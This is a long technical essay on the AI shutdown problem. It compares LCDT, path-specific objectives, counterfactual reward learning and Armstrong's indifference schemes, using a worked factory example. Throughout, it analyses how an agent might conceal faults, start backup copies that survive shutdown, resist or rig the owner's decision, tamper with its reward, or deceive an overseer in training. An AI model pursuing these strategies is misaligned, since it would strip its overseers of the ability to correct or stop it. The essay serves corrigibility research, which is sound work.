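In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Shimi and Hubinger apply a similar cut to every decision other than the one the agent is making. Ordinary causal decision theory (CDT) picks the action with the best causal consequences. Their version, lonely CDT (LCDT), first cuts the last link of every causal path from the agent's decision to another decision, including the agent's own later ones. Each of those other decisions then gets the distribution that would follow from the agent's prior expectation about what it will do itself.

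In the factory, the prior supplies the chance p in the earlier table, and Report beats Conceal whatever the prior is. But the prior need not be accurate. In the ten-step game, an LCDT agent that expected to make few paperclips would also expect no press, and would set out to make ten. This avoids the odd randomising by letting the agent be wrong about its own behaviour. Shimi and Hubinger don't know how to compute the prior, though it makes no difference in the problems they consider.

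LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives. Deception is hard to define, so LCDT rules out the broader category of plans that work through other agents' reactions. In one test problem, an agent can't tell whether it is in training, where an overseer watches it, or in deployment, where nobody does. Defecting earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment, and ends the game. Cooperating earns nothing and moves the agent to the next stage. With one stage of each, an agent that cooperates with probability 3/8 averages about 1.56, whereas one that always defects gets 1. An LCDT agent doesn't believe that cooperating gets it past the overseer, so it always defects. Its designers want this because they can then see the bad behaviour in training and correct it.

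The drawback is that the agent also can't do anything useful through people. It wouldn't ask someone to open a door, for example. If the extra unit of output from reporting the fault came from the human repairing the machine, the agent would give that unit no value, so it would lose nothing by concealing the fault. Shimi and Hubinger accept this because they mainly have another use in mind, in which the agent predicts what some trustworthy system of people would do and outputs the same thing.

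LCDT is more stable than the updating repair. Hubinger argues that an LCDT agent would never choose to abandon it, because the agent doesn't believe that modifying itself would change its later decisions. A commenter pointed out that the same belief might lead the agent to delete itself to free disk space, since it expects its future self to behave the same way regardless. More generally, the agent would accept any amount of harm to other agents' choices for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that LCDT is meant to make an agent honest about such plans, not to make the plans good, so designers would catch them in training.

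The same commenter doubted that the agent's model of the world is coherent. Suppose an LCDT agent near a person flying a kite expects to burn the kite with probability 0.1, and so gives the person a 0.9 chance of still having a kite to steer. When the agent considers burning the kite, it has to keep that figure at 0.9. It must then believe either that burning the kite does nothing, or that the kite is gone and the person will very probably go on flying it. Another participant pictured the person holding a string with nothing on the end. Hubinger accepted the incoherence because it arises only while the agent is choosing and doesn't affect what it learns. That addresses a worry about false beliefs, but the agent still bases its choices on the incoherent model. The problem would come up constantly in a factory, where almost anything the agent does changes what some person is able to do next.

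A third objection applies more directly to the shutdown button. Suppose a person is about to press one of two buttons, and the agent swaps their wires. The swap changes what the person's choice does without influencing the choice itself, and LCDT doesn't cut that causal path. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to hide the rewiring from people it thinks it can't influence. The commenter agreed, but noted that it would have no reason to reveal the rewiring either. Designers who correct each case they notice may end up with an agent that rewires things in ways they don't notice.

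All of this assumes that the agent's model labels people as agents. If it represents a human as a mass of neurons, none of which makes a decision, LCDT cuts nothing and the agent is free to manipulate. DeepMind's paper *Discovering Agents* (2022) offers an algorithm that identifies which variables in a system are decisions and which objectives they serve. Using it requires knowing how the system behaves under interventions, which for a human who can press a shutdown button includes how they would respond to changes that nobody has made.

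## Using the decision that would follow a trusted default policy

The designer chooses a default policy in advance, works out what the human would decide if the agent followed it, and uses that decision in the score whatever the agent actually does. This avoids the circularity that arises when the baseline comes from the agent's own behaviour, where the designer has to find behaviour that is consistent with the decision it produces.

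Armstrong proposed a version of this in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, using two probability distributions over actions. The agent optimises one of them, and the other, which nobody optimises, determines how likely each decision is. Armstrong's version conditions on the decision, so it has the lottery problem. The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues sets the decision by intervention instead.

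### The default's decision with the agent's action

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A shutdown decision is both, because a designer who could say in advance which decisions were right wouldn't need to ask the human, and a capable agent has many ways to influence the human's answer. People also sometimes leave a variable out of the reward to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences. Leaving shutdown to the human separates roles in this way.

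The objective builds on the path-specific effect, which Judea Pearl defined in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). This effect compares an action a with a default action ā, but passes the difference between them only along chosen arrows of the causal diagram. Every other arrow carries the value it would have had under ā.

For the shutdown problem, the designer blocks every arrow through which the agent's first action could reach the human's decision, H. The score of action a is then

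U_{π, a, H_ā}(ε).

H_ā is the decision the human would have made after the default action, and π is the policy the agent expects to follow later. ε stands for all background chance events, such as whether the fault is serious and whether the lottery ticket wins. Strictly, the path-specific effect is this quantity minus the utility of the default, but the default's utility is the same for every a, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking.

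With the two stand-in utilities, the agent maximises the average over ε of

H_ā · R^N + (1 − H_ā) · R^S,

where R^N and R^S depend on the agent's real action and H_ā doesn't.

Suppose the default policy in the factory is to report the fault honestly, and the owner then requests shutdown half the time. Report scores 0.5 × 10 = 5, Conceal 4.5, Backup 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 20 = −4.5 and Lottery 0.5. The agent reports the fault because Report has the highest score.

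The agent also obeys a real shutdown request, because the objective blocks only effects that come after the action the agent is choosing. The human has already decided by the time the agent chooses its second action, so the score uses the real decision, and the agent receives R^S if the human requested shutdown.

### Fixing the decision, its probability or the human's rule

"What the human would decide under the default" can mean several things. Suppose the owner requests shutdown exactly when a report shows a serious fault, and half of all faults are serious.

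The formula above fixes the *decision* separately for each set of background events. For example, H_ā is a request to shut down if a factory has a serious fault, and permission to continue if the fault is minor.

A cruder score fixes only the probability of a shutdown request. It draws the decision at random, with a 0.5 chance of shutdown, regardless of how serious the fault is. This gives the right average number of shutdowns, but in the wrong factories.

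A designer could also fix the owner's *rule*, "stop if the report shows a serious fault", and apply it to whatever the agent actually reports. This resembles the click model that Everitt and colleagues suggest for recommender systems. It protects the owner's judgement from manipulation, since the agent gains nothing by talking the owner into a laxer rule. But the agent still gains by deceiving the owner, because it can hide the evidence that the rule depends on. Conceal again scores 8.1, and Report scores 5.

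### Keeping the same background events

The difference between fixing the decision and fixing its probability matters whenever something outside the agent's control affects both the decision and the outcome. In the coin example, where a human presses the button after heads, the path-specific score of the sensible policy is its true value of 1.5, because the press still happens in the cases where the coin landed heads. Taylor and Olah's rule doesn't account for the coin because it draws the decision independently of how the coin landed.

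The same link protects the agent from bad bets. Suppose a trader sells a contract that costs one unit of output and pays four if the fault is serious and the owner lets the factory run. With an honest default, the score never includes a case where the contract pays out, so buying it lowers the score of Report from 5 to 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. If the score draws the decision independently, half the factories that stay open have a serious fault. The contract then raises the score of Report to 0.5 × (10 − 1 + 0.5 × 4) = 5.5, so the agent buys it and always loses money.

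Resistance no longer gives the agent a reason to hide the fault, as it did under causal indifference. When the default is an honest report, an agent that reports honestly is scored on the decision the owner really makes. Nobody's wish is overridden, so Report keeps its full score of 5. Conceal can score at most 4.5, because it produces 9 units in half the cases and nothing in the rest.

These advantages come from a compromise between conditioning and the interventions in causal indifference. The path-specific score keeps the decision's connection to its causes, but only to those that operate under the default, so the agent can't exploit a connection that it creates itself. Lottery scores only 0.5 because the ticket has no influence on the owner after an honest report. If the designer made Lottery the default, the factory in the score would stay open only after a winning ticket. Lottery would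 then score 1 and Report 0.01.

The protection against resistance weakens as the agent departs from the default. Suppose the agent reports the fault and also switches to a faster process, which raises output to 10.5. If the owner hears about the process, the chance that the owner wants a shutdown rises from 0.5 to 0.7. In a fifth of all cases, the score now favors keeping the factory open against the owner's wishes, and resisting subtracts 6 units. The score is 0.5 × 10.5 − 0.2 × 6 = 4.05, which is lower than the score for Report. If the agent can hide the new process, there is no extra resistance and the score is 5.25. The best plan is therefore to report the fault and hide the new process.

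### Why the score needs a simulator

To calculate the score of Conceal, the designer needs to know what the owner would decide after an honest report and how much the factory would produce after concealment, given the same background events. Nobody can run the same factory both ways. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) treats path-specific effects as cross-world counterfactuals, which combine events from two incompatible versions of the world.

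Experiments are enough when an action affects the owner and the output by separate routes and the background events behind each variable are independent. The designer can then measure the two effects in different trials and combine them. The model must include any shared cause, such as the seriousness of the fault, as a separate variable.

This fails if the action changes some third variable that affects both the owner and the output. Suppose an honest report brings in an engineer, whose inspection helps the owner decide and also improves the machine. Scoring Conceal requires the owner's decision *with* the inspection and the output *without* it, but no trial contains both. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness, because the calculation requires it to have one value along one path and a different value along another.

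*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) credits Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) with the criterion that a path-specific effect can't be identified when there is a recanting witness. Even unlimited experimental data would then not determine the effect. Farquhar and colleagues reverse the criterion, writing that an effect can't be identified if and only if there is *no* such variable, though the example they give is a variable of this kind. They still conclude correctly that experiments generally can't identify the path-specific effects they need, except for effects over a single time step.

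The 2021 paper proposes another definition of a path-specific effect, under which experiments can identify the effect even when there is a recanting witness. But this effect differs from Pearl's, so a designer would have to check separately what it rewards in a shutdown problem.

Sometimes a designer can split the action into parts instead. The interventionist paper represents this with an expanded diagram, in which separate parts of the original cause act along different paths. In the factory, an experimenter might run the machine as the agent proposes but show the owner the report that the default would have produced. That would be an ordinary experiment, but it requires the report and the running of the machine to be separable, which they no longer are once the owner sends in an engineer.

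A simulator avoids the difficulty because a program can run the same world twice. It runs the default with one random seed and records the owner's decision. Then it restarts with the same seed, runs the agent's real action and inserts the recorded decision. Farquhar and colleagues say the independence assumptions needed for this can hold by construction in simulation. For a real shutdown decision, though, the simulator needs a model of how a particular human reacts to things the agent may never have shown them.

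A poor simulator doesn't bring back the agent's incentive to influence the shutdown decision, as long as the agent can't affect the simulator's estimate of how likely shutdown is. But a bad estimate may lead the agent to build a backup.

### Three estimates of what would happen naturally

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the "natural" distribution of a delicate variable z, given the current situation s.

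- A *policy baseline* forecasts z under a hypothetical trusted policy π̄, in symbols z̄ ∼ p_π̄(z later | s, z now). They consider this the most principled choice, if the designer can simulate the whole system well enough.
- A *state baseline* uses a rule for how z usually changes from its present state, without specifying a policy: z̄ ∼ p̂(z later | s, z now). It works if the designer knows how the variable tends to develop.
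- A *fixed state* assumes that z stays as it is: z̄ = z now. It needs only a record of the present value, and suits variables that change little.

If the estimate depends on anything that follows from the agent's current action, the incentive returns. The usual proofs that training converges apply only if the estimate also doesn't depend on the policy the agent is learning. Taylor and Olah's rule uses the agent's own policy, so it doesn't meet this condition.

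The policy and state baselines both replace the decision in the original formula with a weaker substitute, a fresh sample from a forecast. The forecast starts from the current situation, so an agent that has already seen the coin can still use it if the coin is part of s. But the sampled decision is independent of events that s leaves out. For example, if nobody yet knows how serious the fault is, the sample can't reflect its seriousness, and the trader's contract looks profitable again.

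A fixed state is an awkward baseline for a shutdown decision because the owner hasn't made the decision yet, so it has no current value. The nearest equivalent is "no request so far", which sets the chance of shutdown to zero. A fixed state works better for political opinions, since someone's opinions today are a reasonable guess at their opinions tomorrow.

The factory shows how much depends on that chance. Call it p, and suppose there is no resistance. The scores then have the same form as under Taylor and Olah's rule, and the advantage of Backup over Report is

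11(1 − p) − 20p − 10(1 − p) = 1 − 21p.

Backup therefore beats Report when p is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. In general, if a copy adds g units of output and subtracts k units after a shutdown request, the agent starts it when p is below g/(g + k).

| Baseline | p | Report | Conceal | Backup | Lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: honest report | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | Report |
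| Policy: concealment | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.9 | Report |
| State: owners stop 2 per cent of factories | 0.02 | 9.8 | 8.82 | 10.38 | 0.98 | Backup |
| Fixed state: no request so far | 0 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 1 | Backup |

An agent whose default is concealment still reports the fault, because the default only supplies the owner's decision and the agent doesn't have to imitate it. But a default that concealed faults more successfully would push p below 1/21, and the agent would start the copy. Report, Conceal and Lottery would all score 0 under a default that always ended in shutdown, so the agent would have no reason to prefer honesty.

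Carey and Everitt treat causal indifference as a special case of a path-specific objective. Equal weights amount to a baseline with p = 0.5 in every situation. This keeps p well above 1/21 here, but the value isn't based on anything about this factory or its owner. A good policy baseline uses an estimate of how often the owner would stop an honestly run factory. If such stops are rarely needed, that estimate may be below 1/21. In that case the more realistic baseline leads to the backup, and the designer has to raise the penalty for copies.

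### A default unlike the agent

A reply to *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* describes what can go wrong if the default doesn't resemble the AI's real behaviour. Suppose the default is to act at random, and people would see no need to press the button if the AI did that. The AI is then scored as if a press were almost impossible, so it makes no effort to check whether anyone has pressed the button, even though its real behaviour may give people good reason to press it. Armstrong suspected that his method might behave oddly because there may be no natural choice of default.

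If the baseline probability of shutdown, p, differs from the real one, the agent can take too little precaution or too much. Suppose a safety device would prevent a loss of 20 units in a shutdown but reduces output by c if the factory stays open. The agent installs it when 20p is greater than c(1 − p). With a baseline of 1 per cent, it gives up at most about 0.2 units of output for the device, even if its real behaviour leads to shutdown half the time. With a baseline of 50 per cent, it would give up the whole output of 10, even if real shutdowns were very rare.

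Honest reporting is therefore a useful default in the factory. It gives the owner the relevant facts, and because the agent ends up reporting honestly too, the estimate of how often the owner requests shutdown is also accurate. But the score doesn't guarantee that the agent will act as the default policy would. If the agent finds a much better way to run the factory that alarms people more often, the baseline stays at 0.5 and the agent prepares for too few shutdowns.

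One commenter suggested using a default distribution that predicts the AI's behaviour reasonably well. A more capable system that only answers questions might predict the behaviour of a weaker AI that acts. But the prediction must account for how the weaker AI behaves when scored against that same prediction, which brings back the self-consistency problem that a fixed default was meant to avoid.

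Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020 to prevent reward tampering. The method draws a second action from the agent's current policy, separately from the action the agent takes, and gives feedback on the second action. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a policy baseline in which the default is the agent's own policy. This default stays close to the agent's real behaviour but changes as the agent learns.

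### Tests on a path and in a recommender system

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in two experiments, published in 2022. In the first, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, whom the agent can push into the river. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the baseline fixes it as "on the path".

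The standard agent barges the person into the river and takes the short path. The agent with the path-specific objective gains nothing from barging, because its score is calculated as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long path. A third agent uses the path-specific objective but has a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. The last column of the table subtracts 11 for each barge, a penalty that none of the agents receives in training.

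| Agent | What it does | Average reward | After the penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random actions | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Judging by its figures, the third agent knocks the person into the river in about one run in twenty. It then takes the short path, because its baseline now starts from the person's real position. It responds to a change it did not plan, as a shutdown agent should after a real request. But it has no reason to help the person out of the river. A factory agent that misled the owner by accident might likewise take the owner's mistaken belief as its new starting point, especially with a fixed-state baseline.

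The puzzle shows that the algebra works, but the paper acknowledges that an ordinary penalty would have worked just as well. A person is either on the path or not, and the default is obvious.

The second experiment uses a simulated recommender system from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), a study of learning systems that change the data they later face. Small neural networks choose among ten types of article for ten types of user. A click earns a reward and makes users of that type more likely to return. Users also become slightly more interested in whatever they see. Every ten steps, the training process replaces the worst networks with copies of the best, which favors networks that make users more predictable.

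The designers treat users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they don't mind the system winning users with good service. The path-specific variants train the networks as usual and change only the score used to select which networks to copy. The fixed-state variant calculates that score using users' original preferences, the policy-baseline variant uses the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, and the state-baseline variant uses preferences in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more attractive at each step.

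Across 100 random seeds, all three variants reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline doing slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. The choice of baseline therefore seems to have mattered little here, whereas in the factory it determines whether the agent reports the fault or builds a backup.

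The experiment also tested context swapping, the remedy that *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* proposes. It moves the networks between separate groups of users, so that a network is less likely to benefit from its own influence. At first this reduced the drift, largely because the networks learned more slowly. Later it made them more accurate, and the drift grew. Accurate systems show each user the same topics more often, which strengthens the user's interest in those topics even if the system gains nothing from this.

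Some preferences drifted even when the recommendations were entirely random. Removing the incentive therefore slowed the change but couldn't stop it.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) later compares path-specific objectives with shielding in two simple games about deception. Neither game includes a human who can shut the agent down. A shield monitors what the agent is about to do and replaces unsafe behaviour with that of a safe reference policy. Both methods need a trusted policy. Shielding sometimes runs that policy, so the policy must be competent as well as safe, whereas a path-specific objective only needs a forecast of how people would react to it. But shielding doesn't require knowing what anyone would have decided in a counterfactual world.

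*MONA* (2025) applies the same graphical test to agents that optimise one step at a time and rely on people's approval to reward good long-term plans. It proves that such an agent has a control incentive over the state and rewards at the current step, but none over later ones. The agent would therefore have no control incentive over a shutdown request several steps away, even without a baseline for that request. Instead, the people giving approval have to anticipate where each step leads.

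Researchers have run shutdown experiments, but with other objectives. Hudson scored agents as if they had refused a shutdown request, and Cullen, Garland and colleagues trained agents to be neutral about how long they run. Carey's 2024 thesis analyses shutdown with the same kind of causal diagrams, but is entirely theoretical. A direct test of the path-specific objective would need a simulated overseer who reacts to the agent's reports, and several default policies that lead to different rates of shutdown.

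### Side effects on the human's decision

The drift under random recommendations illustrates an assumption behind the method. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. A puzzle box is stable but easy to manipulate. It opens under the right pressure in the right places, but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Similarly, asking users to type "Delete my_repo" before they delete their work prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. The path-specific objective is meant for variables like these, which need protection only from an agent that is trying to influence them.

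A shutdown decision may change as a side effect of the agent's actions. Suppose a new machine would raise the factory's output to 10.2 but drown out the alarm that warns the owner of faults. The agent reports the current fault honestly and installs the machine, which scores 0.5 × 10.2 = 5.1, compared with 5 for Report alone. If the owner relies mainly on the alarm, the real chance of a shutdown request may fall from 50 to 10 per cent. The agent gains nothing from that fall and would have installed the machine anyway, but the owner loses as much control as if the agent had deliberately disabled the alarm.

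Such side effects can be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who finds the most radicalising content the most interesting. A recommender optimised only to interest the user will then radicalise them without any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues recommend examining how much information the delicate variable and the utility carry about each other, following *Counterfactual control incentives*, a 2021 post by Armstrong and Gorman. A comment on that post describes the remaining agent as short-sighted. The agent does less to change the user's opinions than the most profitable strategy would, but the diagram still has an arrow from the posts it shows to those opinions.

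Whether this counts as an incentive depends on the definition. Carey uses a separate term, "impact incentive", for an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence helps the agent or is only a by-product. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader definition of an incentive to influence people because the usual one excludes some predictable influence as an accidental side effect. The noisy machine passes the test under the usual definition, but a designer who cares about the owner's access to information should want it to fail.

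Farquhar and colleagues think stability is most plausible for systems that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political opinions. A factory owner is neither isolated from the factory nor used to having several agents compete for their attention. A single example, such as the noisy machine, is enough to show that the owner's decision is unstable, but proving it stable would require checking every ordinary way the agent might run the factory.

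## Using the decision the human would make without the agent

To choose a trusted default policy, the designer has to know how a well-behaved agent would run the factory. It may seem simpler to ask what the human would decide without the agent, since an agent that does nothing or doesn't exist can't have manipulated anyone.

"Without the agent" can mean that the agent is switched on but does nothing, that nobody ever built it, or that the human decides before anyone deploys it. These readings lead to different baselines, and each needs a further assumption to define one.

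### Inactive, absent or not yet deployed

If the agent is inactive, the factory still contains a machine with a shutdown button, and the owner can decide whether to press it. The designer must still specify what counts as doing nothing and when it begins. The same question arises in research on low-impact AI, which tries to limit how much an agent changes the world. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) distinguishes a world in which the agent has never acted from one in which it stops acting now. The paper points out that if a self-driving car entering a bend does nothing from now on, it will crash. A passenger would hit the emergency stop, so this baseline would make shutdown almost certain even for a car that drives well. If the car had never acted, it would still be parked, and nobody would have a reason to stop it.

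Low-impact baselines have other faults that don't carry over to shutdown. An agent penalized for any difference from its starting state may prevent other people from changing things. One penalized for differences from a world in which it never acted may undo its own earlier work, even when doing so is harmful. A shutdown baseline replaces the human's decision in the score and is never compared with the real decision, so the agent gains nothing by making the two match.

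If nobody ever built the agent, there is nothing to shut down and so no decision to copy. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, instead define their baseline without the AI as the world in which its start signal doesn't arrive. The signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They add that if the signal were blocked, people would probably doubt their estimate of the odds and try to switch the AI on again, so the AI would soon be present in the baseline too.

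A designer who uses this reading has to assume that nobody tries again and specify what the owner is deciding. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that people can't see whether it is active. An owner could then decide to press a button without knowing whether there was anything to stop. Alternatively, the designer could ask whether the owner would close the factory, which exists with or without the agent. But an owner might want to keep the factory open and switch the agent off.

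Asking the owner before deployment gives a real answer that the agent can't change, but the designer has to choose the question. If the question is whether the agent should run, an owner who is about to switch it on will almost certainly say yes, which puts the chance of shutdown near zero. The designer could instead ask for a rule, such as "stop if there is a serious fault". If the rule is applied to the agent's reports, the agent still has an incentive to hide the fault. If it is applied to the fault itself, the owner has to describe the fault in advance, but a shutdown button is most useful for faults that nobody foresaw.

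An early answer can also go out of date. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy material. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, and he later returns to his old views by chance. An AI that pursues the recorded preferences will show him the material until he is a conspiracy theorist again. Recording his preferences periodically may not help, because by the next recording he may again want the AI to continue.

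The same paper considers scoring each moment by the preferences the person would probably have had by then if the AI had done nothing. This baseline includes changes in preference that the AI didn't cause. An owner who plans to close the factory tonight would close it even if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to start the two-day batch. Using a preference recorded before the owner made that plan would allow the batch to go ahead. The drawback is that the baseline leaves out anything the person could have learned from the AI.

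### Learning a goal the agent can't influence

The closest detailed proposals concern agents that learn their goals from people. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that acts to maximise its reward function, the rule that scores what happens, while still learning what that function is. Such an agent may steer its learning towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

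Let R be a possible reward function, μ a possible environment, and h the complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each reward function after each history. Armstrong and colleagues call it uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ), which depends only on the environment, gives the same result for every history:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

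The agent's actions can then change its knowledge of the right goal, but not the goal itself. An earlier post, *uninfluenceable agents*, explains more simply that the outcome depends only on an outside fact that the agent doesn't control.

Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1. If the parents are certain to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one only reveals an answer that was already settled. If the mother always says banker and the father always says doctor, the process is riggable, because the child picks the career by picking whom to ask.

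If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the expected result is the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child still influences it by choosing whose answer counts. Armstrong's correction for biased actions similarly permits the robot that tosses a coin to decide about shutdown, but the stronger requirement that the process be uninfluenceable forbids the coin toss.

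A counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the instruction refers to what someone *would have* written had nobody switched the agent on, a forged message tells the agent nothing about that. Formally, the designer fixes a policy π and defines

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h).

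The envelope works even when the agent is absent because a person can still write down a goal, but a shutdown request has to refer to a machine.

Armstrong and colleagues test the idea in a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent weights the two careers equally. The counterfactual agent uses a fixed policy of walking to the mother, so her answer defines the correct reward.

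| Parents' answers | What the ordinary learner does | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother what it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent even chances | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The experiment scores both agents by the mother's answer, and the counterfactual agent is designed to follow that answer, so its higher rewards are expected. The ordinary learner's behaviour is more informative, especially in the second row, where it avoids a question because it has learned what the answer will be.

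If the fixed policy in this experiment had been to stand still, no parent would have given an answer, and the counterfactual reward would have put half the weight on each career whatever the parents thought. The agent would then have taken the money every time.

### Counterfactual reward functions

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) apply the same idea to a reward function written as a computer program, which a user can correct while the agent runs. The agent might rewrite the program or avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent optimise the program that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed safe policy. The agent's real actions still determine what happens in the world, but the reward function comes from the hypothetical case in which it followed the safe policy.

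In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks. The program switches to rewarding diamonds if the agent visits the user, and the agent can also change the program by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent sets the program to reward both and collects both. Under the safe policy, the agent walks to the user and stays there. A counterfactual agent that knows how the user responds can predict that the program would reward diamonds under the safe policy, so it collects diamonds.

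This safe policy also goes to the human. If it stood still, the human would never correct the program, and the counterfactual agent would collect rocks.

Everitt and colleagues show that the only reason such an agent could have to influence the real program is to learn more about the imagined one. They assume that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions and gives no information about how the world will change, and that the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on later versions of the program.

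The first assumption is hard to maintain for shutdown, because an owner who wants to stop the agent may warn other people or cut the power, whatever the agent does in response. The agent's remaining reason to gather information can also lead it to cause harm. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user, and an agent subject to shutdown could do the same to find out what the owner would have decided without it.

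### What an idle machine can't reveal

Suppose the factory's owner would shut down an idle machine 1 per cent of the time, perhaps because it wastes electricity. With this baseline and no resistance, the path-specific scores are as follows.

| Action | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.99 × 10 | 9.9 |
| Conceal | 0.99 × 9 | 8.91 |
| Backup | 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 20 | 10.69 |
| Lottery | 0.99 × 1 | 0.99 |

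The agent starts the backup because 0.01 is below the 1/21 threshold. In reality, an honest report leads to a shutdown request half the time, and the copy then keeps running.

The main drawback of leaving the agent out is that a human who hasn't seen it act can't react to its faults, which are the main reason for having a shutdown button.

The decision about an idle machine also carries no information about how serious the fault is, since nobody has told the owner there is one. The trader's contract on a serious fault therefore looks attractive again, raising the score of Report to 0.99 × (10 − 1 + 0.5 × 4) = 10.89, even though the contract never pays when the owner acts on an honest report.

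Resistance also becomes a problem again. Suppose every owner who would stop the idle machine would also stop it whether the agent reports the fault or conceals it. After a report, the owner wants a shutdown in 50 per cent of cases, but the baseline decision is a shutdown in only 1 per cent. In the other 49 per cent, the score sets the decision to "continue" against the owner's wishes. If resistance then lowers the score by 6 units, Report falls to 9.9 − 0.49 × 6 = 6.96 and Backup to 7.75. Concealment leaves only 9 per cent of cases in conflict and scores 8.37, so the agent hides the fault.

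A designer can avoid much of this by having the imagined agent tell the owner about the fault and then do nothing. The baseline chance of shutdown is then 0.5, and the agent reports honestly. The safe policies in which the agent visits the mother or the user work similarly because they give the human a chance to say something useful. But the baseline then becomes the decision that would follow a default policy, not the decision the human would make without the agent, and the designer has to choose what the agent tells people under that policy.

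### Scoring by the baseline or obeying it

Suppose the agent reports the fault and the owner presses the button, but would not have pressed it if the machine had been idle. The agent's next action depends on how the designer uses the baseline.

If the baseline is used only to score the first action, the real request still determines the second, so the agent stops, although a poor baseline may have led it to prepare badly, for example by starting the backup. If the baseline replaces the request, the agent continues because the owner of an idle machine would have let it. The owner's shutdown button then works only when the baseline decision is also to shut down.

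An agent with the path-specific objective obeys the human's real request, whereas an agent using counterfactual reward learning follows the request the human would have made in the baseline. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. The same follows from the definition of an uninfluenceable process, in which the right goal depends only on facts about the environment. Pressing the button then matters only as evidence of what the human would have decided in the imagined case.

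Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. A shutdown button modifies the agent's goal in this way, so an agent whose goal depends on the real button can't have an uninfluenceable goal. A designer who wants a working button therefore has to use the baseline only to score what the agent does before the human decides.

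Farquhar and colleagues classify both reward-learning proposals as policy baselines. This is accurate about incentives, since both remove the path from the agent's actions to the protected variable, but it leaves out a difference in timing. Their own forecast restarts from the current situation at every step, so it takes account of any request the owner has already made. A counterfactual reward function assumes the agent has followed the safe policy from the beginning, so after a year it depends on what the user would have done during a year of safe behaviour, regardless of what the real user has asked for.

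One argument for ignoring the real request is Everitt and colleagues' suggestion that the decision under a safe policy may be a good guide to what an unmanipulated person wants. This is plausible when the human is correcting a detail of the goal. The argument is weaker for shutdown, because wrongly stopping usually loses some output, while wrongly continuing may do irreversible harm.

Armstrong's stratified indifference, an earlier scheme, mixes the two uses. It groups possible cases by what the human would choose if the agent took a default action, such as doing nothing, and scores each group by the utility for that choice. After the human actually chooses, the agent still follows the real choice. Armstrong designed the grouping to stop lottery schemes, and it removes the gain from tying the human's choice to a winning ticket.

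But in the factory, the scheme counts output in 99 per cent of cases, including when the owner actually shuts the factory down and output falls to zero. Report therefore scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and Conceal 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the same as for an ordinary maximiser. If a copy would keep producing 11 units after a shutdown, Backup scores 10.69, and the agent values the copy because the copy won't obey. Armstrong recognised that such an agent would want to control its future self. The path-specific objective avoids this conflict because it is calculated as if the agent also acted on the baseline decision, so a real shutdown doesn't lower the score of an honest report.

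Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that accepts every real correction. At each moment it plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions. When the user changes that function, it follows the new one. In the grid, it neither avoids the user nor changes the program itself, and it ends up collecting diamonds. In the factory, it would plan as if no request will ever come, so it would start the backup, but it would stop when asked.

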